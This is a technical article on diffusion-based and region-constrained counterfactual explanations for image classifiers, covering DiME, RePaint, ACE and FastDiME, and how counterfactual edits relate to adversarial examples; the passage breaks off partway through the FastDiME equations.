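# Region-constrained and inpainting-based diffusion counterfactuals for image classifiers

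## Counterfactual images, adversarial examples and diffusion models

A counterfactual image is an edited copy of a picture that an image classifier assigns to a different class from the original. Comparing the two pictures shows what would have to change for the classifier to decide differently. Since 2022 researchers have used diffusion models, the generative networks that produce many synthetic photographs, to make such edits look natural. Unrestricted methods could edit the whole picture and changed too much at once. Some methods developed from them let the diffusion model redraw only one region and keep every other pixel fixed.

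An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns a probability $f(y \mid x)$ for every class $y$ on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest probability. The classifiers discussed here are deep neural networks, and people cannot tell why such a network made a decision by inspecting its millions of parameters. Attribution maps, an older kind of visual explanation, are heatmaps that score each pixel's importance for the classifier's output. They show which pixels mattered but not what about those pixels mattered.

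Counterfactual explanations were first used with tabular data. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) recounts the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, in which a bank's algorithm refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. For images, the method starts with a factual image, whose classification needs explaining, and a target class, which the classifier should predict after the image is edited. For example, if painting black and white stripes on a horse makes the classifier predict "zebra", the edited image is a counterfactual image for that target class.

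In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues ask that a counterfactual be valid (the classifier gives the target class a high probability), realistic (the result could pass for a natural image) and close to the original (the edit is the smallest meaningful change that achieves this, for instance a new animal on the old background). Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, also want the changes to be sparse, so that the explanation stays simple, and diverse across repeated runs. They insist on realism because, if an edit introduces artefacts unlike anything in the training data, a viewer cannot tell whether the intended change or the artefacts flipped the output.

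In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) explains that a counterfactual should also stay close to the original input because every unnecessary change misleads people about what caused the decision. Suppose a bank shows a refused loan applicant an alternative application that would have succeeded, in which her gender is different along with the features that affected the decision. She will think her gender was part of the cause, even if changing it made no difference to the model's output.

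### The same optimisation problem as an adversarial example

Written down, the search for a counterfactual $x'$ of a factual image $x^*$ with target class $y$ is

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x^*, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f(k \mid x') = y,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two images. In practice one usually minimises a sum instead, $d(x^*, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y)$, in which $d'$ measures how far the output is from the desired one and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off.

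This is also how one constructs an adversarial example, an input changed so that the classifier's output flips although a human sees no change in anything relevant to the class. For an ordinary image classifier, the solution to the problem is typically the factual image plus a faint, noise-like pattern. The classifier assigns this image to the target class with high confidence, but a person sees no difference between the two images.

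Researchers disagree about how counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name" and attributed the difference to badly chosen distances and unrealistic images. Browne and Swift reject both explanations. They argue that a distance favouring sparse changes does not solve the problem, since other researchers have flipped classifiers by altering a single, plainly visible pixel, and that adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. In their view, the two procedures are formally equivalent, and the difference lies in what the inputs mean, since income means something to a loan applicant but the value of one pixel does not.

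Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, because only adversarial examples must be misclassified. A classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) likewise treats the two as similar problems with different requirements. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent.

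Freiesleben's perfect classifier shows that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, but this helps little in explaining a real image classifier, for reasons he gives himself. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and photographs of different classes lie far apart in it. The minimisation looks for the nearest point that the classifier assigns to another class, and that point is therefore very likely to be one that the training data did not cover, where the classifier's output is unreliable. Such a point often looks perfectly realistic because it is almost identical to the factual image, and only the classifier's label for it is wrong.

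A realistic change that a person can see and understand therefore has to come from outside the optimisation problem. One source is a robust classifier, trained to withstand adversarial changes. Pushing its prediction towards a target class produces visible, meaningful edits, but this explains only robust classifiers, which Augustin and colleagues point out are not competitive in accuracy. The other source is a generative model that has learned what real images look like and pulls the edit towards them.

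### How a diffusion model makes and edits an image

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Its forward process takes a clean image $x_0$ and, over $T$ steps, replaces a little of the signal with Gaussian noise each time, in amounts $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ that its designers fix in advance. The steps compose, so one can jump straight to any noise level:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

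As $t$ increases to $T$, the factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until only noise remains. During training, a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture $x_t$ of a sampled image and sampled noise at a sampled step $t$.

The reverse process uses that prediction to remove noise in small steps. At each step, the network takes $x_t$ and outputs a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t, t)$ and a covariance $\Sigma_\theta(x_t, t)$, and the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from the normal distribution with those parameters. Repeating this from pure noise down to $t = 0$ produces a new image that resembles the training data.

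To edit an image rather than generate an entirely new one, diffusion methods usually add noise to the factual image up to an intermediate level $\tau < T$, then run the reverse steps from there. The coarse layout survives the noise, and the model redraws the finer detail. Augustin and colleagues start from step 100 of 200. DiME, the first counterfactual method to use a diffusion model, starts from step 60 of 200.

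### Steering with a classifier

So far nothing points the image towards the target class. Classifier guidance supplies the push. Bayes' rule gives $\log p(x_t \mid y) = \log p(x_t) + \log p(y \mid x_t) - \log p(y)$, and since the last term does not depend on the image, the gradients satisfy

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

The diffusion model already provides the first term on the right, the score, as its predicted noise, negated and rescaled, $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The second term is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the target class. The sampler applies it by shifting the mean of each reverse step from $\mu_\theta$ to $\mu_\theta + s\,\Sigma_\theta \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$, where the guidance scale $s$ controls the strength of the guidance. If the diffusion model is trained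 without class labels, all information specific to the target class comes from the classifier, as an explanation of that classifier requires.

The formula needs a classifier that works on noisy images. Dhariwal and Nichol, who proposed the scheme for image generation, trained one for the purpose. Retraining does not suit an explanation, because a classifier retrained on noise is no longer the one being explained. But a heavily noised image is far outside the training data of a classifier trained on clean ones, so its gradient is a poor guide to making the image look more like the target class. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), which introduced DiME, measured the effect on a small set of face images. Applying the classifier directly to the noisy images flipped its prediction for 19.7% of them, compared with 8.6% without guidance. Computing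 the gradient once on the factual image and reusing it at every step flipped 70.0%, but ignored whatever the edit had already changed. DiME flipped 97.9%.

DiME's remedy is to show the classifier a clean image every time. At step $t$ it sets the guided image aside, runs the ordinary unguided reverse process from $x_t$ all the way down to a finished picture $\tilde{x}$, and computes the classifier's gradient there. Carrying that gradient back through all $t$ denoising steps would take too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead treat $\tilde{x}$ and $x_t$ as linked by the one-line forward formula, which turns the chain rule into division by a constant:

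$$\nabla_{x_t} L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\, \nabla_{\tilde{x}} L.$$

Generating an explanation this way is slow. Each one takes sixty guided steps, and each of those requires an inner run of up to sixty more, for a total of about 1,800 passes through the diffusion network.

A cheaper remedy replaces the inner run with the clean-image estimate, the diffusion model's one-step prediction of the finished image. Tweedie's formula, a classical result in statistics, gives the average of all the clean images that could have led to a given noisy one:

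$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} \approx \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The right-hand side is the forward formula solved for $x_0$, with the network's guess in place of the true noise. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses this estimate in DiME, so computation grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically. The paper reports a twentyfold speed-up at comparable quality. The gradients are also steadier, because DiME's inner run yields one random clean image per step, while the estimate averages over all the clean images that run could produce.

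However, neither the diffusion model nor the clean-image estimate rules out adversarial edits. When Augustin and colleagues guided the diffusion with a non-robust classifier, the images hardly changed visibly, even when they applied the classifier to the clean-image estimate and averaged its gradients over several altered copies. In one example, the classifier gave an edited image of a ladybird a 0.99 probability of being a weevil, although it still looked like a ladybird. To fix this, they added a second, robust classifier and projected its gradient to within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier under study. This makes the edits visible and realistic, but the explanation of the first classifier then depends partly on the second.

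### Scores

A handful of numbers recur in the comparisons between methods:

- Flip rate: the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class.
- FID: a distance between the feature statistics of edited and real images, lower being more realistic.
- sFID: the same distance, taken between edits and images other than their own originals.
- S³: how similar the factual and counterfactual images are in the feature space of a separate network.
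- COUT: a score from -1 to 1 for how fast the prediction moves to the target class as the most changed pixels go in first.
- Non-adversarial rate: the share of successful flips that also flip a separately trained classifier.

FID in particular comes out low for any edit that copies most of its pixels from the original.

### DiME and the edits that spill over

DiME is still a reference point. It has no mask, but a descendant, *MaskDiME* (2026), uses the classifier's gradients to build adaptive masks that confine the edit. DiME's loss adds three terms: a classification loss for the target class, a perceptual loss that compares the clean image with the factual one, and a small penalty on pixel differences. If the result does not change the classifier's prediction, DiME raises the weight of the classification loss from 8 to 10 and then to 15, and stops if that also fails.

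Jeanneret and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, with a classifier for the attributes "smile" and "young". The method flipped the classifier's decision for 97.6% of images on "smile" and 98.9% on "young". For "smile", its FID was 3.17, compared with 29.4 for DiVE, the best earlier method in their comparison, which flipped only 44.6%. Faces kept their identity slightly less often when the target was age. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this is because evidence of age is spread over the whole face, while evidence of a smile is in one place.

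The two closeness terms penalize change across the whole image but do not forbid it in any region. Every pixel is also noised and denoised, whether or not it affects the classifier's output. In the small face experiment, among the images that flipped, the average pixel difference from the original was 0.0430 for DiME and 0.0492 for the run with no guidance. The comparison is not clean, because only DiME has penalties that limit change, but noising and denoising alone are enough to produce changes of the size seen in a finished counterfactual. In the face images, pendants and hands came out with altered shapes. In their later paper, Jeanneret and colleagues note that denoising may change a person's hairstyle when the target is only the smile.

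The best-known illustration comes from Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*. The factual image shows a jay on a branch, which the classifier labels correctly, and the target class is "bulbul", another songbird. The counterfactual looks realistic, stays near the original and flips the prediction, but it also changes the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. It was made with a later unconstrained method than DiME, apparently that of Augustin and colleagues, which supplied the unconstrained images for a user study containing the same jay. When Sobieski and colleagues adapted DiME to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it flipped none of the images in three test tasks, although they had searched for good settings first.

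Any of the four changes may have moved the classifier from "jay" to "bulbul", alone or together with the others. A viewer who knows birds will attribute the new label to the head and feathers, because people use these to tell the two species apart. But the counterfactual would look the same if the classifier had learned from its training photographs to associate captions with species.

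## What it means to limit an edit to a region

To separate changes like the four in the jay photograph, Sobieski and colleagues propose deciding in advance which pixels an edit may alter. They made one counterfactual of the jay in which only the head could change and another in which only the body could. The classifier predicted "bulbul" for both, and the branch and caption did not change.

They define a region-constrained counterfactual as a sample from

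$$p\Big(x \;\Big|\; \arg\max_{k} f(k \mid x) = y,\;\; (\mathbf{1}-R)\odot x = (\mathbf{1}-R)\odot x^*\Big).$$

Here $x^*$ is the factual image, $x$ the edited one, $f$ the classifier and $y$ the target class, which must differ from the class that $f$ assigns to $x^*$. The mask $R$ is 1 at pixels in the editable region and 0 elsewhere, $\mathbf{1}$ is a mask of ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays pixel by pixel. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}-R$ sets the editable region to zero, so the second condition, the region constraint, requires the two images to agree everywhere else. The distribution of natural images is $p$, which a generative model approximates.

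Since the pixels outside the mask are known, only the content $x_R$ of the editable region remains to be drawn. With $x^*_{\setminus R}$ for the fixed pixels, the definition amounts to

$$p(x_R \mid x^*_{\setminus R},\, y) \;\propto\; p(x_R \mid x^*_{\setminus R}) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k f(k \mid x_R, x^*_{\setminus R}) = y\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The factor $p(x_R \mid x^*_{\setminus R})$ describes ordinary inpainting, that is, content that fits its surroundings. The indicator removes every filling that does not make the classifier predict the target class. Sobieski and colleagues approximate such a sample by steering an inpainting model with the classifier's gradient, so an occasional output misses the target.

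Unlike the minimisation problem for ordinary counterfactuals, the definition contains no distance $d$, so an edit may repaint the editable region completely. The mask also doesn't have to depend on the classifier, and a person can draw it by hand.

The constraint limits what may change, but the classifier still receives the whole image, so both $x_R$ and $x^*_{\setminus R}$ appear in the indicator. Sobieski and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method because the classifier can use the unchanged surroundings while the region is still being generated. New content may also affect the prediction only in combination with existing content. In their example, a bird gains a red eye, which might sway the classifier only because of some other feature that was already in the image.

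Limiting an edit to a region is different from limiting what the classifier sees. In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise young faces from photographs in which only the top, middle or bottom was visible. Counterfactuals for these classifiers mainly changed the hair, the wrinkles, or the facial hair and neck, respectively. These classifiers had no other evidence to use, whereas an ordinary classifier can still use the whole image when only the edit is restricted.

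### Constraints, penalties, local edits and heatmaps

A penalty on large edits is a much weaker requirement than a region constraint. The difference is easy to see in a distance that gives each pixel $i$ its own weight:

$$d_w(x^*, x) = \sum_i w_i\, |x^*_i - x_i|.$$

The usual L1 penalty gives all pixels the same finite weight, so any pixel may change if the change lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty. A perceptual penalty, which compares the original and edited images in a network's feature space, also has a finite weight. A region constraint sets $w_i = \infty$ outside the mask and $w_i = 0$ inside it, so pixels outside the mask cannot change, however much changing them would lower the classification loss.

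A region constraint can be combined with a penalty on the size of the change, since the constraint does not limit how much changes inside the mask. *MaskDiME* keeps DiME's L1 and perceptual penalties and adds masks. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines a term that favours images close to the original with a mask computed from gradients.

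An edit can also turn out to be local without any constraint. Every edit satisfies the definition if one takes $R$ to be the set of pixels that changed, so the definition has content only if someone fixes the mask without looking at the finished edit. Jacob and colleagues give an example using a classifier that predicts whether a car may move forward. For one driving scene, it predicted "stop". Their method, free to alter anything, changed two small spots, turning the traffic light green and switching off the brake lights of the car in front. One cannot tell from this edit whether both changes were necessary. When they ran the method again with only the traffic light open to change, the prediction flipped even though a stopped car was still blocking the way.

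A heatmap marks a region of an image without changing it. Most heatmaps explain the predicted class without reference to an alternative. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a crested auklet, a seabird, for which a heatmap may mark the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak. Many of these regions look similar in a red-faced cormorant. To change the classifier's prediction from one species to the other, the paper's method selected only the beak. Heatmaps are still useful for region-constrained editing because they can be turned into masks.

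### Four difficult masks

If $R$ is 1 everywhere, the region covers the entire image and the region constraint becomes $0 = 0$, which has no effect. The counterfactual is then a sample from all natural images that the classifier assigns to the target class. For the jay, this could be a bulbul in another garden, photographed from another angle. This differs from an ordinary counterfactual, which must stay close to the original, because the definition enforces closeness only through the fixed pixels. In practice, Sobieski and colleagues restore some closeness by starting from a mixture of noise and the region's original content. Their inpainting model was trained with masks covering 20 to 30% of the image. It can handle about 40 to 45%, but its results deteriorate beyond that. If the mask is empty, no image qualifies, because the only candidate is the factual image itself.

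The definition does not mention objects, so a mask may cover only part of one. Sobieski and colleagues used hand-drawn masks to change a classifier's prediction from "cat" to "tiger" by giving a tiger's colouring to only the paws or only the snout. In a photograph of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini was enough to change the prediction. Few people would call a cat with a tiger's paws a tiger. The factor for natural images does not rule out such pictures, because under conditioning each admissible filling's probability depends on how natural it is relative to the other admissible fillings. If all of them are odd, the sample will be odd too.

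Edits limited to a region can often flip a classifier's decision even when the region is chosen at random. Sobieski and colleagues paired photographs at random with irregular masks covering 10 to 20% of the image, regardless of where the animal was. Edits inside these masks flipped 87.6% of images between "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), 96.6% between "cheetah" and "cougar", and 96.9% between two breeds of cat. A successful flip is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on the edited region for its original decision.

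When an edit can change only the background, a flip in the classifier's decision can be very informative. Jacob and colleagues let only the buildings in a street scene change and found that green or red gleams on the facades could switch the driving classifier to "move forward" or "stop". Their method keeps the outline of every object, so it could not have added a new traffic light to a wall. An inpainting model has no such restriction. Given the grass beside a horse, it could satisfy the definition by painting a zebra there, and the flip would not show whether the classifier relies on grass. One has to check what the model painted before concluding that a classifier relies on the background.

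It may also be unclear which part of an image is the background. Sobieski and colleagues took a photograph of a volcano and a seashore, which the classifier labelled "volcano", and allowed only the seashore to change. The prediction became "seashore" once the water turned a lighter blue and stone-like shapes appeared.

**A mask that moves.** Some methods compute a new mask $M_t$ at every denoising step. Weng and colleagues mark the pixels where the clean-image estimate already differs from the factual image, while *MaskDiME* takes those with the largest classifier gradients: the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for its other tasks, slightly enlarged. In *MaskDiME*, each step then combines two images:

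$$z_{t-1} = M_t \odot (\text{guided denoising step}) + (\mathbf{1} - M_t)\odot \tilde{z}_{t-1},$$

where $\tilde{z}_{t-1}$ is the factual image with the amount of noise that belongs to step $t-1$. At the last step that amount is zero, so the finished picture equals the factual image everywhere outside the last mask, $M_1$. Any pixel that changed earlier and then fell outside the mask has its old value back. The result satisfies the region constraint with $R = M_1$, but nobody knows $M_1$ before the run ends. The content inside it may also have formed next to changes that later disappeared.

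*MaskDiME* argues for moving masks because a fixed one cannot follow a change such as a spreading smile. In its example, a fixed mask left an abnormal patch near the corner of the mouth. With a moving mask, however, one can no longer test a chosen region, for example to see whether changing the head alone would be enough to change the classifier's decision. Sobieski and colleagues also distinguish methods by whether the region can be chosen. They write that earlier methods with masks, including that of Weng and colleagues, always derive them from the classifier, while their own definition accepts a mask from any source.

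### Forerunners before diffusion models

Goyal and colleagues exchanged patches between two photographs. Besides the factual image $x^*$, their method needs a "distractor" $x'$, a real photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class. They split the classifier into an early part $\phi$, which turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, and a late part, which turns the grid into class probabilities. The edited grid is

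$$\phi^* = (\mathbf{1}-a)\circ \phi(x^*) + a \circ P\,\phi(x').$$

The vector $a$ holds a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, $\circ$ multiplies each cell by its entry in $a$, and the matrix $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells so that any cell can go in any position. The aim is to flip the prediction with as few replacements as possible. An exact search would take too long, so the method tries every pair of cells, keeps the replacement that most raises the target class's log-probability, and repeats until the prediction flips. On photographs of 200 bird species, with a grid of 49 cells, this took an average of 7.4 replacements for a random target class and 5.3 for a similar-looking species.

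The vector $a$ acts as a hard mask on features, and the search chooses it. The method doesn't produce an edited photograph. Goyal and colleagues pasted the matching image patches together for illustration, but the classifier's decision was based on the altered grid. New content could come only from the distractor, and the match could fail when the two birds stood differently. In one case the method replaced a bird's head with the other bird's long legs. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) addressed such mismatches by requiring the swapped regions to show the same body part and by drawing on several distractors. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) continues the work on swapping and also selects regions by their meaning.

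Goyal and colleagues also tested whether such explanations teach people more than heatmaps do. They trained 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart. The students then classified 78.8% of new photographs correctly if their training feedback had shown the swapped regions, 74.3% if it had shown a heatmap, and 71.1% if it had shown neither. The advantage of swapped regions over heatmaps reached only 51% statistical confidence, which is no real evidence of a difference.

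Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, brought in inpainting. They wanted to know which part of an image would most change the decision if the classifier had not seen it. Earlier methods had covered the part with grey, blur or noise, which produces pictures unlike any the classifier met in training. Chang and colleagues instead averaged the classifier's output for a class $c$ over plausible fillings:

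$$f(c \mid x^*_{\setminus R}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_R \sim p(x_R \mid x^*_{\setminus R})}\big[f(c \mid x_R, x^*_{\setminus R})\big].$$

The fillings come from the inpainting factor of the definition by Sobieski and colleagues, without the indicator for the target class. The method uses the classifier only to help find the mask. It learns a probability of replacement for each pixel and penalises the size of the region. It looks either for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the original label, or for the smallest region that preserves the label when the inpainting model fills in the rest. Chang and colleagues preferred the second search because the first produced more artefacts. They suspected that the first search was too easy because it could raise the score of any of the 999 other classes, much as a search for adversarial examples can.

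The method leaves pixels outside the replaced region unchanged, so the region is a hard constraint on edits to real images. But nothing steers the infill towards a chosen class, so a goose whose head the model has painted over may not become another bird. The final output is a heatmap of the learned probabilities.

Jacob and colleagues, in 2022, were the first of these three groups to let a user name a region and obtain a new image for a chosen class. Their generator $G$ builds a picture from a layout $S$, which labels each pixel as road, car, traffic light and so on, and from one code $z_c$ for the appearance of each category $c$. The user picks a set $C$ of categories. The method then adjusts only the codes in $C$ to minimise

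$$L_{\text{decision}}\big(f(G(S,z)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{c} \lVert z_c^* - z_c \rVert^2,$$

where $z_c^*$ are the codes of the factual image. The choice of $C$ is a hard constraint on the codes, while the sum is a soft penalty on how far the chosen ones move. For three faces in the supplement to *STEEX*, changing only the skin, neck and nose lowered the classifier's score for "young" from between 0.74 and 0.95 to 0.12 or less. Changing only the hair and eyebrows lowered it to between 0.19 and 0.46, which was also enough to flip the prediction.

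Because the layout was fixed, Jacob and colleagues' method could not move, add or remove objects. It also used one code for all cars in a scene, so a user could not ask about the nearest car alone. A successor called OCTET can also change where objects stand, according to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021). *SAFE* (2023) objects that when a user of either method selects the features to change, the result may lie far from the classifier's decision boundary, in which case the edit is larger than needed to flip the decision.

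Holding a region's codes fixed also does not keep its pixels unchanged, because the generator redraws the entire image from its codes and reconstructs the factual image slightly inaccurately. The classifier therefore receives small changes outside the user's selection along with the intended edit.

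## Masks taken from the edit itself and filled by inpainting

A diffusion model can avoid such stray changes because, at any noise level, part of the picture can be replaced with an equally noisy copy of the original. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) uses this to inpaint with any diffusion model trained to generate whole images. The model needs no training on masks, so the editable region can have any shape.

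Sampling starts from pure noise. With $M$ for the mask and $x^*$ for the original image, each step draws one version of the known pixels and one of the missing pixels, then joins them:

$$\begin{aligned}
x^{\text{known}}_{t-1} &\sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,x^*,\; (1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})I\big)\\
x^{\text{new}}_{t-1} &\sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t),\; \Sigma_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\\
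x_{t-1} &= (\mathbf{1}-M)\odot x^{\text{known}}_{t-1} + M\odot x^{\text{new}}_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line adds noise to the original, and the second is an ordinary denoising step. The network receives the joined image at the next step, so the content it generates inside the mask depends on the pixels outside it. As with the moving masks, those outside pixels end up unchanged.

On its own, this procedure fills the gap with matching texture but content that doesn't fit. In one photograph of a dog, the model added fur that matched the dog's coat but made no sense in that place. Lugmayr and colleagues attribute the problem to the way each step joins known and generated pixels. The known pixels come from the original regardless of what the model has generated so far, so every join introduces a new mismatch. The network repairs some of it at the next step, but the next join introduces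 another. Late steps also change the image too little to correct earlier mistakes.

Their remedy is resampling. After a join, the sampler adds one step's worth of noise back,

$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\; \beta_t I\big),$$

and denoises again. The noisier image still contains traces of the generated content, now next to its surroundings, so the second attempt fits better than the first. The benefit levelled off at about ten repetitions. Going back a single step may be too little to change what the filling depicts, so the final version goes back ten steps at a time, with 250 noise levels in total. Resampling is expensive. *Score-based diffusion models for accurate crystal-structure inpainting and reconstruction of hydrogen positions* (2026) gives the figures for a milder setting, with three repetitions and jumps of ten steps: 961 steps instead of 200.

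RePaint uses no classifier. It approximates the inpainting factor $p(x_R \mid x^*_{\setminus R})$ in the definition by Sobieski and colleagues, but leaves out the condition on the target class. A counterfactual method that uses RePaint therefore needs another source for the evidence that flips the prediction.

### ACE: an attack, a mask and a merge

Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE; Jeanneret et al., 2023) first edits the whole image using an adversarial attack. It then derives a mask from the edit and uses a version of RePaint to merge the edit with the factual image.

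The attack works through a filter $F_\tau$, which adds noise to an image up to level $\tau$ and denoises it again. ACE looks for the image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{class}}\big(F_\tau(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x^*),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss for the target class $y$ and $d$ is the L1 or L2 distance. The optimiser is projected gradient descent, a standard attack that shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Jeanneret and colleagues run it for 50 updates and drop the usual cap on the total change.

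Without the denoising filter, this would produce the faint, noise-like pattern of an ordinary adversarial example. Denoising removes most such patterns before the classifier receives the image, so they do little to lower the loss. Changes that remain after denoising are more likely to be visible, such as a raised corner of the mouth. The classifier's weights do not change.

On CelebA, $\tau$ is 5 out of 50 steps. A stronger filter could change the face by itself, so Jeanneret and colleagues chose a level at which the filtered photograph still looks like the original and keeps its class. Because the filter is short, they can also backpropagate through every denoising step, whereas DiME had to approximate the gradient. This takes a lot of memory, and in a comparison by Weng and colleagues, ACE needed about eight times as much as DiME but finished in roughly a fifth of the time.

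Jeanneret and colleagues call the result of the attack a pre-explanation. To obtain the mask, they

1. add up the absolute differences between the pre-explanation and the factual image over the colour channels,
2. divide by the largest difference in the image,
3. give each pixel the highest value found in a 15-by-15 square around it, and
4. set the mask to 1 wherever the result exceeds a threshold, which is 0.15 on CelebA.

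The CelebA images are 128 pixels wide, so even an isolated change adds a square to the mask that is more than a tenth as wide as the image. Dividing by the largest difference also makes the threshold relative, so a faint edit and a strong one with the same shape produce the same mask.

The merge starts from the pre-explanation with noise added up to level $\tau$, whereas RePaint starts from pure noise. Before each of the five denoising steps, ACE replaces everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the factual image. The published algorithm runs each step once, without resampling. The content inside the mask therefore stays close to the pre-explanation, and the rest of the final image is identical to the factual image. This stage does not use the classifier.

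### What the mask contributed

Jeanneret and colleagues tested the stages separately on CelebA, using the L1 version of ACE for smiles and the L2 version for age. They scored the pre-explanation, the finished counterfactual, and two versions that denoised the whole image without a mask. One of these two used the attack's shortened schedule, and the other used all of the diffusion model's original, finer steps. They used a separate network to count how many facial attributes had changed.

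| Version | Flip rate, smile (%) | Attributes changed, smile | sFID, smile | Flip rate, age (%) | Attributes changed, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-explanation | 99.82 | 3.48 | 4.63 | 99.55 | 3.76 |
| All steps, no mask | 93.37 | 3.16 | 4.61 | 93.50 | 3.53 |
| Shortened schedule, no mask | 99.97 | 3.43 | 10.30 | 99.77 | 3.13 |
| Shortened schedule with mask (ACE) | 99.86 | 2.94 | 3.97 | 99.35 | 2.94 |

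In the smile results, shortening the denoising schedule raised the flip rate from 93.37% to 99.97% without a mask. Adding the mask to the shortened schedule lowered the rate very slightly, to 99.86%. Jeanneret and colleagues had expected the full schedule to do worse, because the attack had optimised the pre-explanation for the shortened one.

The mask limited side effects. For smiles, denoising with the shortened schedule hardly reduced the number of changed attributes (3.48 to 3.43), but adding the mask lowered it to 2.94. The sFID also improved, from 10.30 to 3.97. In the example images, denoising without a mask altered the hair and the background, and the mask restored both.

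The mask mattered less for age. Denoising alone reduced the number of changed attributes from 3.76 to 3.13, and the mask reduced it by only another 0.19. This could be because the evidence for age is more spread out, but the age test also used the L2 distance, which tends to produce broader edits.

A mask derived from an edit covers whatever areas the edit changed. When ACE changed zebras into sorrels, some of the edits added a background resembling a stable, and in street scenes it put traffic-light colours on buildings. The masks included these areas because the attack had changed them. ACE was also much less reliable on ImageNet than on faces. Its flip rate for zebras and sorrels was 47% with the L1 distance and 81% with L2, and for the two breeds of cat it was 85% and 97%.

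Repeated runs of ACE give very similar results. Jeanneret and colleagues measured the average perceptual distance between counterfactuals generated with different noise, leaving out the merge to make the comparison with DiME fair. ACE scored 0.110 and DiME 0.213. *MaskDiME* later reported only 0.0174 for ACE with the L1 distance. Some of DiME's diversity comes from backgrounds that should not change, so a lower score is not necessarily worse. But a user who wants several different ways of flipping a decision will get little from rerunning ACE.

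In the later *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the same two stages, an attack through a diffusion filter followed by inpainting. They take the mask from the difference between the factual image and a separate edit made with an L1 penalty. Their main addition is to the attack, where they train a network to split the classifier's internal features into those that determine the label and those that merely correlate with it. They then penalise changes to the second group. They acknowledge that the classifier may rely on these correlated features, but consider edits to them uninformative. This is reasonable for someone who wants advice on what to change in the world, but a poor choice for checking a classifier for shortcuts, because the penalty discourages exactly the edits that would expose them.

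### FastDiME: masks during generation

Weng and colleagues object to ACE's order of work. Since the classifier does not guide the inpainting, nothing prevents the prediction from changing back. Their own method, FastDiME, therefore applies masks while the classifier is still guiding the edit. It combines DiME's losses with the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$, and at each masked step it computes

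$$\begin{aligned}
M_t &= \delta(\hat{x}_0,\, x^*)\\
x_t' &= M_t\odot x_t + (\mathbf{1}-M_t)\odot \tilde{x}_t\\
\hat{x}_0' &= M_t\odot \hat{x}_0 + (\mathbf{1}-M_t)\odot x^*
\end{aligned}$$

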